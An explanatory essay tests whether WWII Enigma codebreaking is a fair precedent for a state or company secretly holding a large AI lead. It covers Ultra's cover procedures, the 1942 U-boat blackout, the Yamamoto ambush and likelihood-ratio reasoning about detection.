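# Reading Codes and Using AI: Why a Secret AI Lead Differs from a Secret Codebreak

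## The comparison between secret codebreaking and secret AI progress

During the Second World War, Polish, French, British and American codebreakers read a growing share of Germany's encrypted radio traffic. Germany kept using the compromised machines, and most people in Britain and America first learned of the codebreaking in 1974. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history, or cases close to it, as precedent for the possibility that a state or company could gain a large lead in AI without anyone else noticing. The main objection is that the two advantages are used differently. A codebreaker benefits by listening to one adversary, while the owner of a powerful AI system has to use it on many kinds of task, and other people may see the results.

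### Ciphers, keys and frontier models

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that outsiders cannot read it. A key is the secret setting that sender and receiver use with the cipher for a given day or message. For Enigma, the German cipher machine, the key was the choice and position of the rotors and the pairing of the plugs. The historian Harold Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, puts the number of possible settings of the five-rotor version at six sextillion, a 6 followed by 21 zeros. Cryptanalysis is recovering the message or the key without having been given the key. Passive decryption is cryptanalysis that relies only on intercepted messages, without sending anything to either party or changing anything at either end.

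In AI, a model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which developers adjust a very large set of numbers inside it until it performs well on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), points out that a single model can now hold a conversation, translate, write software, solve some advanced mathematical problems and reason about strategy.

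A recovered Enigma key had a much narrower use. German operators changed settings daily and used dozens of codes, and the codebreakers had to attack each code separately. They did not solve the setting for a message of 26 October 1939 until 17 January 1940, when its contents were probably of little use.

### The argument by analogy

Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Allied codebreaking was a decisive intellectual advance. Mathematicians and engineers solved a problem that the other side thought practically insoluble, and the solution helped to win the war.
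2. The advance stayed secret from its victims for as long as the war lasted.
3. It stayed secret from the public until 1974, although thousands of people had taken part.
4. A breakthrough in AI would also be an intellectual advance, which a fairly small group could make behind closed doors.
5. So a rival's AI breakthrough might also go unnoticed, possibly for years.

Historians disagree about whether Ultra, the intelligence that the Allies drew from Enigma, was decisive. According to the head of British intelligence, Stewart Menzies, Churchill told George VI that Britain owed its victory to Menzies's service. David Kahn, the historian of codes, called intelligence a "secondary factor" and believed that the Allies would have won through manpower and industry even if their intelligence had been worse than the enemy's. Deutsch finds the case for a decisive role strongest between the summer of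 1940 and the summer of 1943, and again at the Normandy landing. The dispute matters for the analogy because an advantage that tips a close contest gives the loser fewer strange events to explain than one that overturns the balance of power. Writers who worry about a secret AI lead usually have the second kind in mind, so the holder of such a lead would have more to hide than the Allies did with Ultra.

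Parts of the Enigma story were published before 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had handled the distribution of Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret*. Deutsch regards the sensation it caused as the most sweeping that any historical revelation had produced. A French officer, Gustave Bertrand, had told much of the story in a 1973 book, but few people in Britain or America took notice of a book in French. Earlier articles, usually in French or German journals, had claimed that the Allies read Enigma, but they mixed the claim with other sensational stories of doubtful worth, and readers discounted all of it. Kahn's own large 1967 history of codebreaking credited the Soviets, but not the Western Allies, with reading Enigma messages.

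More than ten thousand people associated with Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, shared the secret in some way. After 1945 their governments wanted them to stay silent so that the Soviet Union would not improve its ciphers. They also feared that the defeated countries would use Ultra as an excuse for losing, or that critics would accuse the West of having hidden it from an ally. The long silence that followed is good evidence that a large group can refrain from talking, but it concerned finished work. Only the war years provide evidence on whether an owner can hide an advantage while using it against an alert enemy.

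### What different writers infer

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* makes the analogy most directly. Turchin counts the bombe, the machine that tested possible Enigma settings, as an early case of advantage through narrow AI, meaning a system that is good at one kind of task. He supposes that a similar "cryptographic supremacy" might be enough to win a third world war. He also expects that a secret government project could stay ahead of public knowledge, as agencies once did in cryptography, by absorbing everything that open AI research publishes while publishing nothing itself. That reasoning depends on open research, because an agency has less to absorb when companies guard their best models and methods.

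Pruet and colleagues use a different example from the history of codes. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography (a way to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key) and kept it private for years before the open literature described it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that advances inside a small data centre could expose an adversary's secrets while being "essentially impossible" for that adversary to see from outside. Elsewhere in the paper, they say nobody yet knows how observable such discoveries would be. The GCHQ case resembles an AI breakthrough more closely than Ultra does in one respect, because it was a mathematical discovery rather than access to one enemy's messages. That also meant other people could make the same discovery, so a secret of this type can be lost without any leak or detection.

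Comparisons with the atomic bomb lead to a less clear answer. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement, and predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen this gap. Yet it expects China's leadership to find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, was hidden from Congress, but Stalin knew about it. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, describes a slightly earlier episode, in which physicists tried and failed to persuade Niels Bohr that fission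 results should be kept out of print. Aschenbrenner uses it to argue that developers should protect their AGI secrets. He thinks those secrets are currently leaking, which fits poorly with the idea of a breakthrough that nobody notices.

Two works reject the idea of a lasting secret lead, for different reasons. In *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, Robbin Laird (2026) describes the same codebreakers' work as years of move and countermove, in which each new German procedure forced the Allies to adapt. He expects AI advantages to be similarly short-lived and warns against believing that a single secret capability can "win the war". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) judges that China would be unlikely to miss an American project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because others could monitor its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers. *Verifying Restrictions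 on Frontier AI Research* (2026), however, rates AI research as harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only input with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. These two judgements about detection are compatible if *The Manhattan Trap* is describing a huge final push and *Verifying Restrictions* the research that precedes it.

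Some views fall between belief and scepticism. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which considers AI systems rapidly improving AI without the outside world knowing, concludes that this is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

### The three claims of the objection

The objection to the codebreaking precedent contains three claims, and each can fail while the others stand.

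Reading an enemy's codes is passive, whereas a frontier AI model yields its benefit only when somebody uses it to do or make something. An Enigma decrypt contained its information as soon as a cryptanalyst had produced it. The contrast is real but narrower than it sounds. Decrypts also win nothing until a commander acts on them, so codebreaking is passive only up to that point. Some work that AI could do also closely resembles reading. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will be able to infer protected information from unprotected information, and an analyst who ran such a system would never have to access the victim's networks.

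AI use has visible results. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at the Los Alamos laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that the developer to watch for is the one that "goes quiet" so that it can put fusion energy on the grid. That developer's secrecy would end when the power station opened, if not long before. The claim is strongest for external use, where a model's results reach people or systems outside the organisation that built it. Internal use, for example on the developer's own AI research, may leave little for outsiders to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check on one another, accordingly treats secret, internally used systems as harder to monitor than systems that outsiders can use.

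AI has many more uses than a codebreak, which works against only one target. Solving Enigma settings could not help anyone read a cipher of a different design or improve a radar set. Pruet and colleagues observe that gains in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, so the group that first reaches one threshold would probably be first at many. With so many profitable uses, the owner of a secret AI lead has more temptation to use it, and more people are in a position to notice. According to Laird, the desire for returns from broad deployment also pushes states and firms towards openness.

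### Four things an owner can hide

The owner of an advantage can hide that it exists, how large it is, how it works, or what it is used for. Britain hid all four from Germany. In other cases, the owner hides only some of them. In 1947 the Soviet Union made vague claims that the nuclear secret was no longer secret, which by Turchin's account left the United States unsure how far the Soviet programme had got. The Soviet Union was hiding the programme's progress, not its existence.

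Owners sometimes give up one of the four on purpose. According to *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Brendan Green and Austin Long, a state with a clandestine military capability in peacetime can either signal it for political advantage or conceal it to keep it effective in war. States signal more readily when they doubt that the adversary could counter the capability. For AI, the essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* proposes that if general models do little for national security without the context of secret applications, the state can leave the models in the open and keep the context secret, as it already knows how to do.

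Large AI developers cannot hide that they exist or that they are trying to build better models, so a developer with a secret advantage would most likely be hiding its size or its use. The gap of three to nine months that the AI Futures Project guessed at is a secret about size. Ultra was harder to keep secret in this sense, because a German officer who merely believed it existed would have had reason enough to change the ciphers.

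### What counts as a trace

A trace is anything a rival can observe that is more likely if the secret advantage exists than if it does not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation, if the advantage exists})}{P(\text{observation, if it does not})}$$

Suppose you wonder whether your neighbours have gone on holiday. Their windows are dark at three in the morning, which is about equally likely whether they are away or asleep, so the ratio is about 1 and you learn almost nothing. Then you see three days of newspapers on the doorstep. If this happens in 60 per cent of cases when people are away and in 2 per cent when they are at home, the ratio is 30. If you had put the odds of their absence at 1 to 10, multiplying by 30 gives 3 to 1. A clean doorstep has a ratio of 40/98, or about 0.4, and would lower the original odds to roughly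 1 to 25. If the neighbours have asked a friend to collect the papers, the doorstep looks the same whether they are away or not, and the ratio moves back towards 1. An owner of secret knowledge arranges cover, another plausible explanation for his actions, for the same purpose.

The early press claims about Enigma were true, but for most readers they had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the same publications would have printed something similar in any case. Missing traces can mislead too. Turchin argues that the builders of the bombe probably knew that the Axis had no equal to it, because the Axis never mentioned such a capability and never moved to harder codes, as it would have done had it known how easily codes break. This inference works only if successful codebreakers reliably harden their own ciphers, and Deutsch's history suggests that they don't. The German navy read British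 naval messages for years and kept trusting Enigma throughout. The ciphers it broke were not machine ciphers like its own, so the inference still had some force, but much less than Turchin gives it.

### From possession to response

A secret advantage can pass through five stages: possession, use, effect, a rival's inference that the advantage exists, and the rival's response. The first three can leave traces, and the sequence can stop at any point.

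Even a secret capability leaves traces. Bletchley Park had thousands of workers, but Germany was badly placed to notice, not least because the British had turned the German spy ring in Britain. A modern AI developer cannot count on its rivals being so poorly informed. A secret capability may also go unused, or be used to little effect. In 1940, decrypts revealed the essentials of the German order of battle in Norway, but this did the British and French little good. When using the capability does have an effect, the rival has evidence to reason from. In mid-1941 the British used decrypts to reroute Atlantic convoys, and for about two months U-boats attacked only one of about fifty. German staff officers could see that the U-boats were finding few convoys, but they still had to decide whether codebreaking explained this better than luck, radar or spies.

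The objection leaves out how a rival would respond after drawing the right conclusion, which differs between the two kinds of advantage. Deutsch remarks that Germany could hardly have abandoned or repaired Enigma without the Allies soon noticing, so the codebreakers would have known that their secret was out. *The Manhattan Trap* expects a rival of a secret superintelligence project to try stealing its research first and to consider military force if espionage fails. A successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft quiet, so the owner of an AI lead could go on believing it was secret well after a rival had discovered it.

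## Why reading encrypted messages leaves no trace with the sender

To read an Enigma message, the Allied codebreakers had to intercept the signal, guess part of its text, find the day's settings, decrypt the message and translate it. They did all of this on their own side of the front, working from a copy of the signal. This is the basis for the claim that codebreaking is passive, though the claim is truer of the reading itself than of some of the things the codebreakers did to get started.

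### From radio signal to translation

A German clerk set up his Enigma from a printed list of daily keys. The list specified the rotors, the plugboard pairs and the position of a movable ring on each rotor, as Wilcox explains in *Solving the Enigma* (2024). For each message, the clerk set the three rotors to a new starting position and typed the text. Each keystroke sent a current through the plugboard and the rotors to a reflector, which sent it back by another path to light a lamp under the cipher letter. A wireless operator transmitted the letters in Morse code, and a receiving clerk with the same settings typed them in and read off the original.

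Allied listening stations also wrote down the Morse. A receiver sends nothing back, so the wireless operator could not tell whether anyone had intercepted his message. Knowing would not have helped him either. According to Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, the German services had known long before the war that enemies would overhear their radio, and had adopted Enigma for that reason.

The codebreakers then needed a crib, a piece of plain text that they knew or assumed was in the message. O'Reilly's *Appendix I. Cribs, Menus, and Bombe Set-Up* gives the example of a weather station on the Bay of Biscay whose seven o'clock report opened with the same words every morning. Other cribs came from messages that the Germans sent twice, once on Enigma and once in a hand cipher that Bletchley Park had already broken. The clerk in Biscay could see that his reports were repetitive, but he couldn't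 tell from this whether anyone else could read them, because they were just as repetitive when nobody could.

Enigma never turned a letter into itself, and this helped to place the crib. Suppose the intercept reads QFTZWEKX and the crib is WETTER, the German for "weather". If the crib starts under the first letter, a T falls under a T, which is impossible. One place further on, an E falls under an E. Only the third place is left, where T stands for W, Z for E, W for T, E for T, K for E and X for R. (A real crib was usually longer.)

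The bombe then looked for rotor settings that could have produced these pairs. This was difficult because nobody at Bletchley knew how the Germans had connected the plugboard that day. In the example, W becomes T at the third letter of the message, and T becomes W at the fifth. If we guess that the plugboard connects T to A, and at one rotor setting the rotors turn A into K at the third letter, then the plugboard must connect W to K. At the fifth letter the rotors must therefore turn K back into A. If they turn K into M instead, T would have to be connected to both A and M, which is impossible, so the guess is wrong for that setting. The bombe tested all 26 possible guesses at once by running a current through wiring that followed these deductions. At a wrong setting the current usually reached all 26 wires, one for each guess, and the machine moved on. If the current did not reach them all,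 the machine stopped and the operator wrote the setting down.

Three rotors have 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions. A bombe run with a well-made crib typically left fewer than ten of them possible, according to the course text *Bletchley Park and the Bombe*, but the codebreakers had to repeat the run for each possible order of the rotors. The army and air force chose three rotors from five, which gives 60 orders, and the navy chose three from eight, which gives 336. Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, calculates that a single bombe, at about 50 runs a day, would have needed almost seven days to try all the naval orders. Alan Turing's statistical method, Banburismus, could cut the 336 orders to between three and sixty, but it ideally needed 400 messages from the same day.

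Once they had the settings, the staff could use a copy of the machine to decrypt the day's other messages in the same key. Translators in Hut 4, the naval section, put the naval messages into English and sent them by teleprinter to the Admiralty in London. The German operator could not observe any of this.

### Why the likelihood ratio is 1

Everything the sender could observe (his own transmission, the static, the acknowledgement from the other end) came about in the same way whether or not a bombe in England later found his settings. So, for reading alone,

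$$\frac{P(\text{what the sender observes, if the enemy reads the cipher})}{P(\text{what the sender observes, if the enemy cannot})} = 1$$

Suppose a signals officer puts the odds that the enemy reads his cipher at 1 to 20. Each message he sends multiplies those odds by a ratio of 1, so after ten thousand messages they are still 1 to 20. If each message instead carried independent evidence with a ratio of only 1.1, fifty messages would multiply the odds by about 117, to nearly 6 to 1. A secret AI lead that left such faint traces with each use would therefore be much harder to keep secret than Ultra, because its owner would presumably want to use it often.

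The officer can still examine his own machine to learn whether it could be broken. In *Der Fall WICHER*, an article from the journal of the US National Security Agency, Meyer describes how the German navy assigned a lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma in 1944. Within a few months, he showed that a crib of 50 letters was enough to break a key. The navy now knew that an enemy could read Enigma, which was a reason to think it more likely that one was doing so. But Frowein's finding came from mathematics and would have been the same if Bletchley Park had never existed.

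The Germans did see some of the work that made the reading possible. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* describes Gardening, an operation in which the Royal Air Force laid mines partly so that the Germans would report by radio when they had cleared them. The Germans often sent these reports both in Enigma and in a dockyard cipher that Bletchley could read, which gave Bletchley a crib. But Britain had good reason to mine German sea lanes anyway, so the ratio was probably not far above 1.

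Captures were riskier, because a seized codebook does leave a trace with the sender if he learns of it. In May and June 1941 the British seized two weather ships, *München* and *Lauenburg*, in raids planned to obtain naval keys, and in May they also boarded the submarine U-110 while some of its crew were in the water within sight of the boarding party. Wilcox recounts that the British went to great lengths to convince the survivors that the boat had sunk before anyone could board it, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, heard that the code was safe. Naval Enigma is therefore a less pure example of passive decryption than it is usually said to be.

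### One network, one or two days

Each Enigma network had its own keys. The German navy alone used at least fifteen Enigma ciphers during the war. By 1945 Bletchley Park had broken into more than 200 networks across all the services, many of them only irregularly or for a time. Ratcliff cites a report from mid-November 1944 that Bletchley was breaking 77 per cent of air force traffic, 35 per cent of SS traffic, 24 per cent of railway ciphers and 18 per cent of army traffic.

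Reading all the messages on one network often required breaking more than one key. Most naval ciphers had a general key and a second key for officers, whose messages a clerk enciphered twice. Hut 8, the section that attacked naval Enigma, often broke the officers' messages a week or more late. A few ciphers had a third key for staff, which Hut 8 seldom if ever solved.

The keys also expired. A wartime US Navy paper, Crypto Cellar Research's *Mediterranean Enigma*, records that in the U-boat and Mediterranean networks the plugboard connections changed daily, while the rotor order and ring settings usually stayed the same for two days. This helped the codebreakers, because on the second day they already knew the rotor order, and with a crib they could find the remaining settings in under 20 minutes.

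Some knowledge and equipment carried over from one network to another. The rotors had the same wiring, any bombe could work on any three-rotor network, and when a message was sent in two keys, breaking one gave codebreakers a crib for the other. This made the next network easier to break, but they still had to break it. A method that broke many systems at once would have been a different kind of secret.

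Because the advantage depended on so many details of one network, the sender could destroy it without ever finding out that it existed.

### The U-boat blackout of 1942

From August 1941 Hut 8 broke the navy's main cipher, which Bletchley called Dolphin, without needing captured keys. Atlantic U-boats and surface ships both used it. On 1 February 1942 the U-boats switched to their own cipher, Triton, which Bletchley called Shark, and to a new Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. Hut 8 could not read Shark for ten and a half months.

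The extra rotor caused less of the damage than people often assume. Hut 8 had worked out its wiring in December 1941, after a U-boat mistakenly sent a message using four rotors and then repeated it using three. The new rotor could not change places with the others, so there were still only 336 rotor orders. But it could be set to any of 26 positions, where it stayed throughout a message, so each search had to cover 26 times as many settings. On Erskine's figures, a run through 60 rotor orders that took about 17 hours against three rotors would have taken 442 hours, or 18 days, against four.

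Hut 8 also lost its cribs, which was worse. U-boats reported the weather in a short code from a printed book, then enciphered the result on Enigma. A German station on land broadcast the same data in a weaker cipher, which Bletchley's weather section had been reading since February 1941. With a copy of the codebook, Hut 8 could turn that broadcast back into the exact text the U-boat clerk had typed into his Enigma. The German navy replaced the book on 20 January 1942, twelve days before the new machine came in. Without cribs the bombes had nothing to test, and because Shark had separate keys, Hut 8 could not break it through the Dolphin traffic it was still reading.

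On 30 October 1942 three men from HMS *Petard* got into the sinking U-559 near Port Said and recovered the second edition of the weather codebook. Two of them, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned. Erskine could not establish why the documents did not reach Hut 8 until 24 November. After hundreds of bombe runs, the codebreakers found that the U-boats set the fourth rotor to a neutral position when they sent weather reports, because shore weather stations had only three-rotor machines. In that position the four-rotor Enigma worked exactly like the three-rotor one, so Hut 8 could find the other settings with an ordinary three-rotor search and then try the 26 positions of the fourth rotor for the rest of the day's messages. On 13 December Hut 8 sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats.

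Erskine estimates that the recovered traffic probably helped to save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December and January alone. A U-boat's radio operator followed the same procedure on 12 December, when Britain could not read his messages, as on 14 December, when it could. Dönitz had pressed for the fourth rotor because his boats were finding fewer convoys, a result of Britain acting on the decrypts.

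The next interruption came in March 1943, when the navy issued a third edition of the weather book. Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might be unable to read Shark for months. It was reading it again in nine days, using cribs from a second book that the men of *Petard* had carried out of U-559, and it solved Shark for 90 of the 112 days to the end of June.

### Passive and active attacks

Computer security makes the same distinction in general terms. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for engineers who write internet standards, defines a passive attack as one that tries to learn or use information from a system without affecting the system's resources. An active attack "attempts to alter system resources or affect their operation". Passive wiretapping only observes the flow of data, while active wiretapping tries to change the data or otherwise interfere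 with the flow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an active attack more narrowly, as one in which the attacker transmits data to one of the parties, for instance by impersonating the other.

Suppose the British had used a broken Shark key to send a U-boat a false order in Dönitz's name. If the boat acknowledged it, headquarters could see from its own log that it had never sent the order. A garbled signal or a clerk's mistake can also cause such a mismatch, but forgery makes one far more likely, so the mismatch has a likelihood ratio well above 1 in favor of forgery. The British would also have needed the key while it was still in force to forge an order, whereas they could read a day's messages even after that day's key had expired.

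Gardening is not clearly a passive or an active attack. The British did not alter or inject any messages, but they did cause the German navy to send some. An AI model can be an active capability without making an active attack in Shirey's sense. If its owner uses it to design a better engine, the model does not interact with any rival's network, and rivals would notice only the engine, if anything.

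### Messages read years later

Interception has to happen when the sender transmits, but decryption can wait. Shirey defines an off-line attack as one in which the attacker takes data from a target and analyses it on a separate system of his own choosing. Bletchley Park routinely worked this way, often because it had no alternative. Its first break with Banburismus, in November 1940, was into the naval traffic of 8 May. Some days of Shark traffic from 1943 took far longer, and Hut 8 solved the traffic of 2 June 1943 on 15 June 1945, more than a month after Germany had surrendered.

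The longest delay involved three messages that HMS *Hurricane* intercepted on 25 November 1942, during the blackout. Decades later, Stefan Krah wrote software that spread the search across volunteers' computers. It broke two of the three messages, according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of ciphers.

An agency can store traffic that it cannot yet read, in the hope that better mathematics or better computers will make it readable. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The sender cannot detect the break when he transmits, because it has not happened yet, and changing the cipher later protects only later messages. How much value the stored messages lose in the meantime depends on what they contain. A U-boat's position is out of date within days, while the name of an agent or the design of a weapon may still be useful after twenty years.

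### The traces on the codebreakers' side

Bletchley Park was a visible operation. The British Tabulating Machine company built about 210 bombes for use in England, each weighing a ton and standing taller than a man. Chojecki, who worked at Bletchley, remembered official buses carrying the shifts along country roads over a large area, at night and in the blackout. Meyer puts the workforce of the two codebreaking centres in Washington at 13,000. In Dayton, Ohio, where the American bombes came from, about 200 sailors and 600 women from the naval reserve joined a cash-register factory, officially to train on tabulating machines.

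All of these traces were with the codebreakers because they did the work. Breaking a cipher takes people and machinery, but it needs nothing from the sender except the signal he has already sent. A German radio officer could not have discovered Bletchley by monitoring his own network more carefully. The Germans would have needed spies or interrogators to find the people reading their messages.

Germany was most successful at discovering foreign codebreaking in countries it had conquered. After Poland fell, German investigators captured Polish codebreaking staff and papers that included decrypted German messages. Other documents showed that two mathematics students from Posen had been paid exceptionally large salaries. In Marseille in 1943, the Germans uncovered a French interception service with more than 40 stations and 300 trained operators.

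From further away, the Germans got only fragments of evidence that their codes were being read. German cryptographers had concluded that breaking Enigma would take a special machine or a very large punched-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles had managed either. Later, a prisoner in North Africa told interrogators that the British and Americans were working together with a large "park" of punched-card equipment, but nobody followed this up. In August 1943, a German agent in the US Navy Department, whom German military intelligence considered its best in Washington, reported that the Allies were currently reading the orders to U-boats. The naval command left the question open and preferred to suspect radar or treason. A 1940 directive from Hitler restricted who could know what, so the naval command apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts, and the armed forces' cipher office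 never saw the report from Washington.

Meyer concludes that a codebreaking secret can survive even after the enemy hears of it. Germany had proof that the Poles had read Enigma before the war, and it responded by changing the procedure for message settings and adding plugboard connections. Its experts did not know how the Poles had done it, so they fixed what they thought was the weakness.

A codebreaker can also leave a trace in his own messages. German cryptanalysts were reading the Allied convoy cipher, Naval Cipher No. 3, and U-boat headquarters radioed some of what they learned to its boats in messages encrypted with Enigma. A US Navy history hosted by ibiblio lists German messages that contained, or seemed to contain, information from decrypted Allied signals. The Americans could compile the list only because the Allies were reading Enigma.

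In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, argued that if the Allies had read Enigma, his service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it deciphered. The argument was reasonable, but it applied only to the Allied ciphers his service had broken.

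## How acting on a secret can give it away

Deutsch recounts that in the North African campaign, the British usually knew when tankers carrying fuel to General Erwin Rommel's army would sail and by which route. This knowledge harmed Rommel only when aircraft or submarines attacked the tankers. The crews could then see the attackers, and German staff officers could ask how the British had found the tankers. A codebreaker who acts on what he reads therefore shares part of the problem that the objection treats as special to AI. The Allies responded by creating cover for their attacks, and by the middle of the war they had detailed rules for doing so.

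### The rules for using Ultra

The War Department (1943), which ran the US Army, agreed with Bletchley Park in June 1943 that its officers would follow the same rules as British commanders. In the field, normally only the generals commanding armies and air forces, their personal representatives, and their senior intelligence and operations officers could see Ultra messages. They had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it. The commander-in-chief was personally responsible for making sure these rules were followed, because a mistake on one front could deprive the Allies of Ultra on every other front.

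Many people who never saw Ultra still had to act on it. A general who wanted a subordinate to attack something he knew about only from a decrypt had to write an ordinary order that left out the exact time, date and place of the enemy's operation. Nobody could name an enemy ship that Ultra had revealed. Briefing officers could tell pilots only what reconnaissance might have shown, since the enemy might shoot a pilot down and interrogate him.

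The rule that did most to create cover prohibited attacks on a ship or position revealed by Ultra until air or land reconnaissance had also been carried out. Before bombing a tanker, for example, the Allies sent an aircraft to search an area that included the tanker's route. The aircraft's crew found the tanker and the tanker's lookouts saw the aircraft, so the Germans already had an explanation when the bombers arrived. The aircraft worked as cover only if the enemy noticed it. A rule of August 1945, for intelligence from lower-grade codes in the Pacific, made this explicit by requiring reconnaissance early enough for the enemy to think that it had prompted the attack. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a postwar report for the board that oversaw American communications intelligence, reprints that rule and many others.

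But reconnaissance only moves the coincidence from the bombers to the search aircraft, which has now found one ship in a large sea at the first attempt. If that happened every time, the enemy might wonder about the search aircraft instead. Headquarters could make the pattern less striking by also searching empty water, but this would use more fuel and flying hours.

When a reconnaissance flight was impractical, the War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which covered the Pacific and Asia, allowed commanders to use other suitable camouflage. American submarine captains in the Pacific received information from decrypts without being told its source, and the senders added American slang to make it look less like a translated Japanese message.

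Staff officers could also credit a decrypt to a prisoner, a deserter or a secret agent, and they could invent the agent's report if they had to. In the first years of the war the British passed on all their high-grade decrypts as agents' reports. Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, told USCIB that some readers knew the real source and used the reports properly. He said others guessed it, and Bletchley had no control over what they did next. The rest believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

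Later in the war, staffs preferred cover stories that were true. Suppose Allied headquarters in the Mediterranean learned from Ultra that a particular German division was moving up to the front. An officer who wanted to warn the troops there could cite an aerial photograph or a prisoner's statement, but only if he had one. If he didn't, he could write that the Germans had lost many men in that sector and would probably reinforce it, and then list five available divisions, including the one identified by Ultra.

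Sometimes the Allies needed no special cover. During one period in 1944–45, their aircraft bombed villages a dozen miles behind the German front every day. When a decrypt showed that a German division was assembling in a certain village, planners added that village to the target list for the next formation to take off. One more raid was almost as likely without a codebreak as with one, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The owner of a secret can best hide his use of it among many similar actions that he would have taken anyway.

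All this secrecy had drawbacks. A congressional committee that investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor concluded that officials had guarded their Japanese decrypts so closely that many people who needed the information never saw it. Cover stories also deceived people on the Allied side. Most of the US Navy credited its success against U-boats to excellent direction-finding, and Deutsch notes that historians often repeated the cover stories as fact until the 1970s.

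### The killing of Admiral Yamamoto

Most attacks based on Ultra were unremarkable on their own. The best-known exception depended on reading a Japanese naval code. On 14 April 1943, American listening stations picked up the itinerary of Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, who was due to visit bases near the island of Bougainville four days later. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* reproduces part of the message, which lists each departure and arrival, the type of aircraft and the number of escorting fighters.

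Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, knew that an ambush might lead the Japanese to change the code. According to HistoryNet, he accepted the risk because Japan had nobody of comparable stature to replace Yamamoto. He and his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, made up a cover story that the tip had come from Australian coastwatchers, who hid in the jungle near Rabaul and reported by radio. Nimitz also asked that the attack "appear fortuitous".

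The interception was hard to pass off as luck. Cox (2018) explains in *Operation Vengeance* that the nearest American fighters were on Guadalcanal, 400 miles away, and none of the Navy or Marine fighters there could fly that far. The Army's twin-engined P-38s could, but only with extra-large fuel tanks that had to come from New Guinea. On 18 April the P-38s flew a roundabout 600-mile route to avoid detection, heading for a point where their leader, John Mitchell, had calculated that they would meet Yamamoto at 9:34. They met him there, shot down both bombers in his party and killed him.

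The coastwatcher story also barely fit the timing. The itinerary used Tokyo time, two hours behind the Solomons, so Yamamoto was due to leave Rabaul at 8:00 local time. The P-38s had taken off at 7:10. A coastwatcher who saw the bombers leave could have given about an hour and a half's warning of the interception, but the P-38s took almost two and a half hours to get there. The Japanese did not know the fighters' route, however, and a direct flight would have been quicker, so they could not have dismissed the story on timing alone.

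Commanders told the pilots who flew the mission that the target was an important person and that coastwatchers had supplied the information, but the pilots soon worked out that the information came from intercepted messages. Some of them talked about the mission afterwards. The Navy was so angry that it gave Mitchell the Navy Cross instead of the Medal of Honor it had recommended him for.

The Americans also had to keep quiet about their success. Their analysts concluded almost immediately from changes in Japanese radio traffic that Yamamoto was dead, but Japan did not announce his death until 21 May. If the Americans had announced it first, they would have shown that they had known who was on board.

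On 10 September 1945, eight days after Japan signed the surrender, the N.Z. Press Association's *Yamamoto's End* reported from New York that the Americans had known his route because they had broken the code.

### The attacks on the U-boat tankers

From the spring of 1942, the German navy sent out large submarines that carried fuel for other U-boats. Without them, most U-boats could not make long cruises or sustain an attack on convoys. By May 1943 these tankers had completed 390 refuellings, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. U-boat headquarters announced most refuelling meetings by radio several days ahead, and sometimes two weeks, so the Allies could still use a decrypt that arrived late.

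In the winter and spring of 1943 the Allies knew the time and place of many of these meetings but, as far as anyone knows, attacked none of them. Between June and December they sank ten of the tankers, which left the Germans with two. People have disagreed ever since about what caused the change and how risky it was.

*Growth, Significance and Decline of the U-boat Refueling Fleet*, a chapter of an American study from the end of the war, attributes the Allies' early restraint mainly to a lack of ships, though it allows that fear of exposing Ultra may have played some part. Every available warship was defending convoys or looking for German blockade runners. The Allies had two carriers for hunting submarines in the Atlantic that spring, and five in the summer and autumn.

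Kenneth Knowles had run the Atlantic section of the US Navy's combat intelligence. In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977), he recalled that the Americans sometimes used Ultra more directly than the British did, though never without a sighting or a direction-finding fix to back it up. They also told fewer people about it. At the Navy's headquarters, only Knowles, his deputy and one enlisted man handled the decrypts. The commanders at sea did not know that Ultra existed, and received estimates of U-boat positions that supposedly came from direction-finding.

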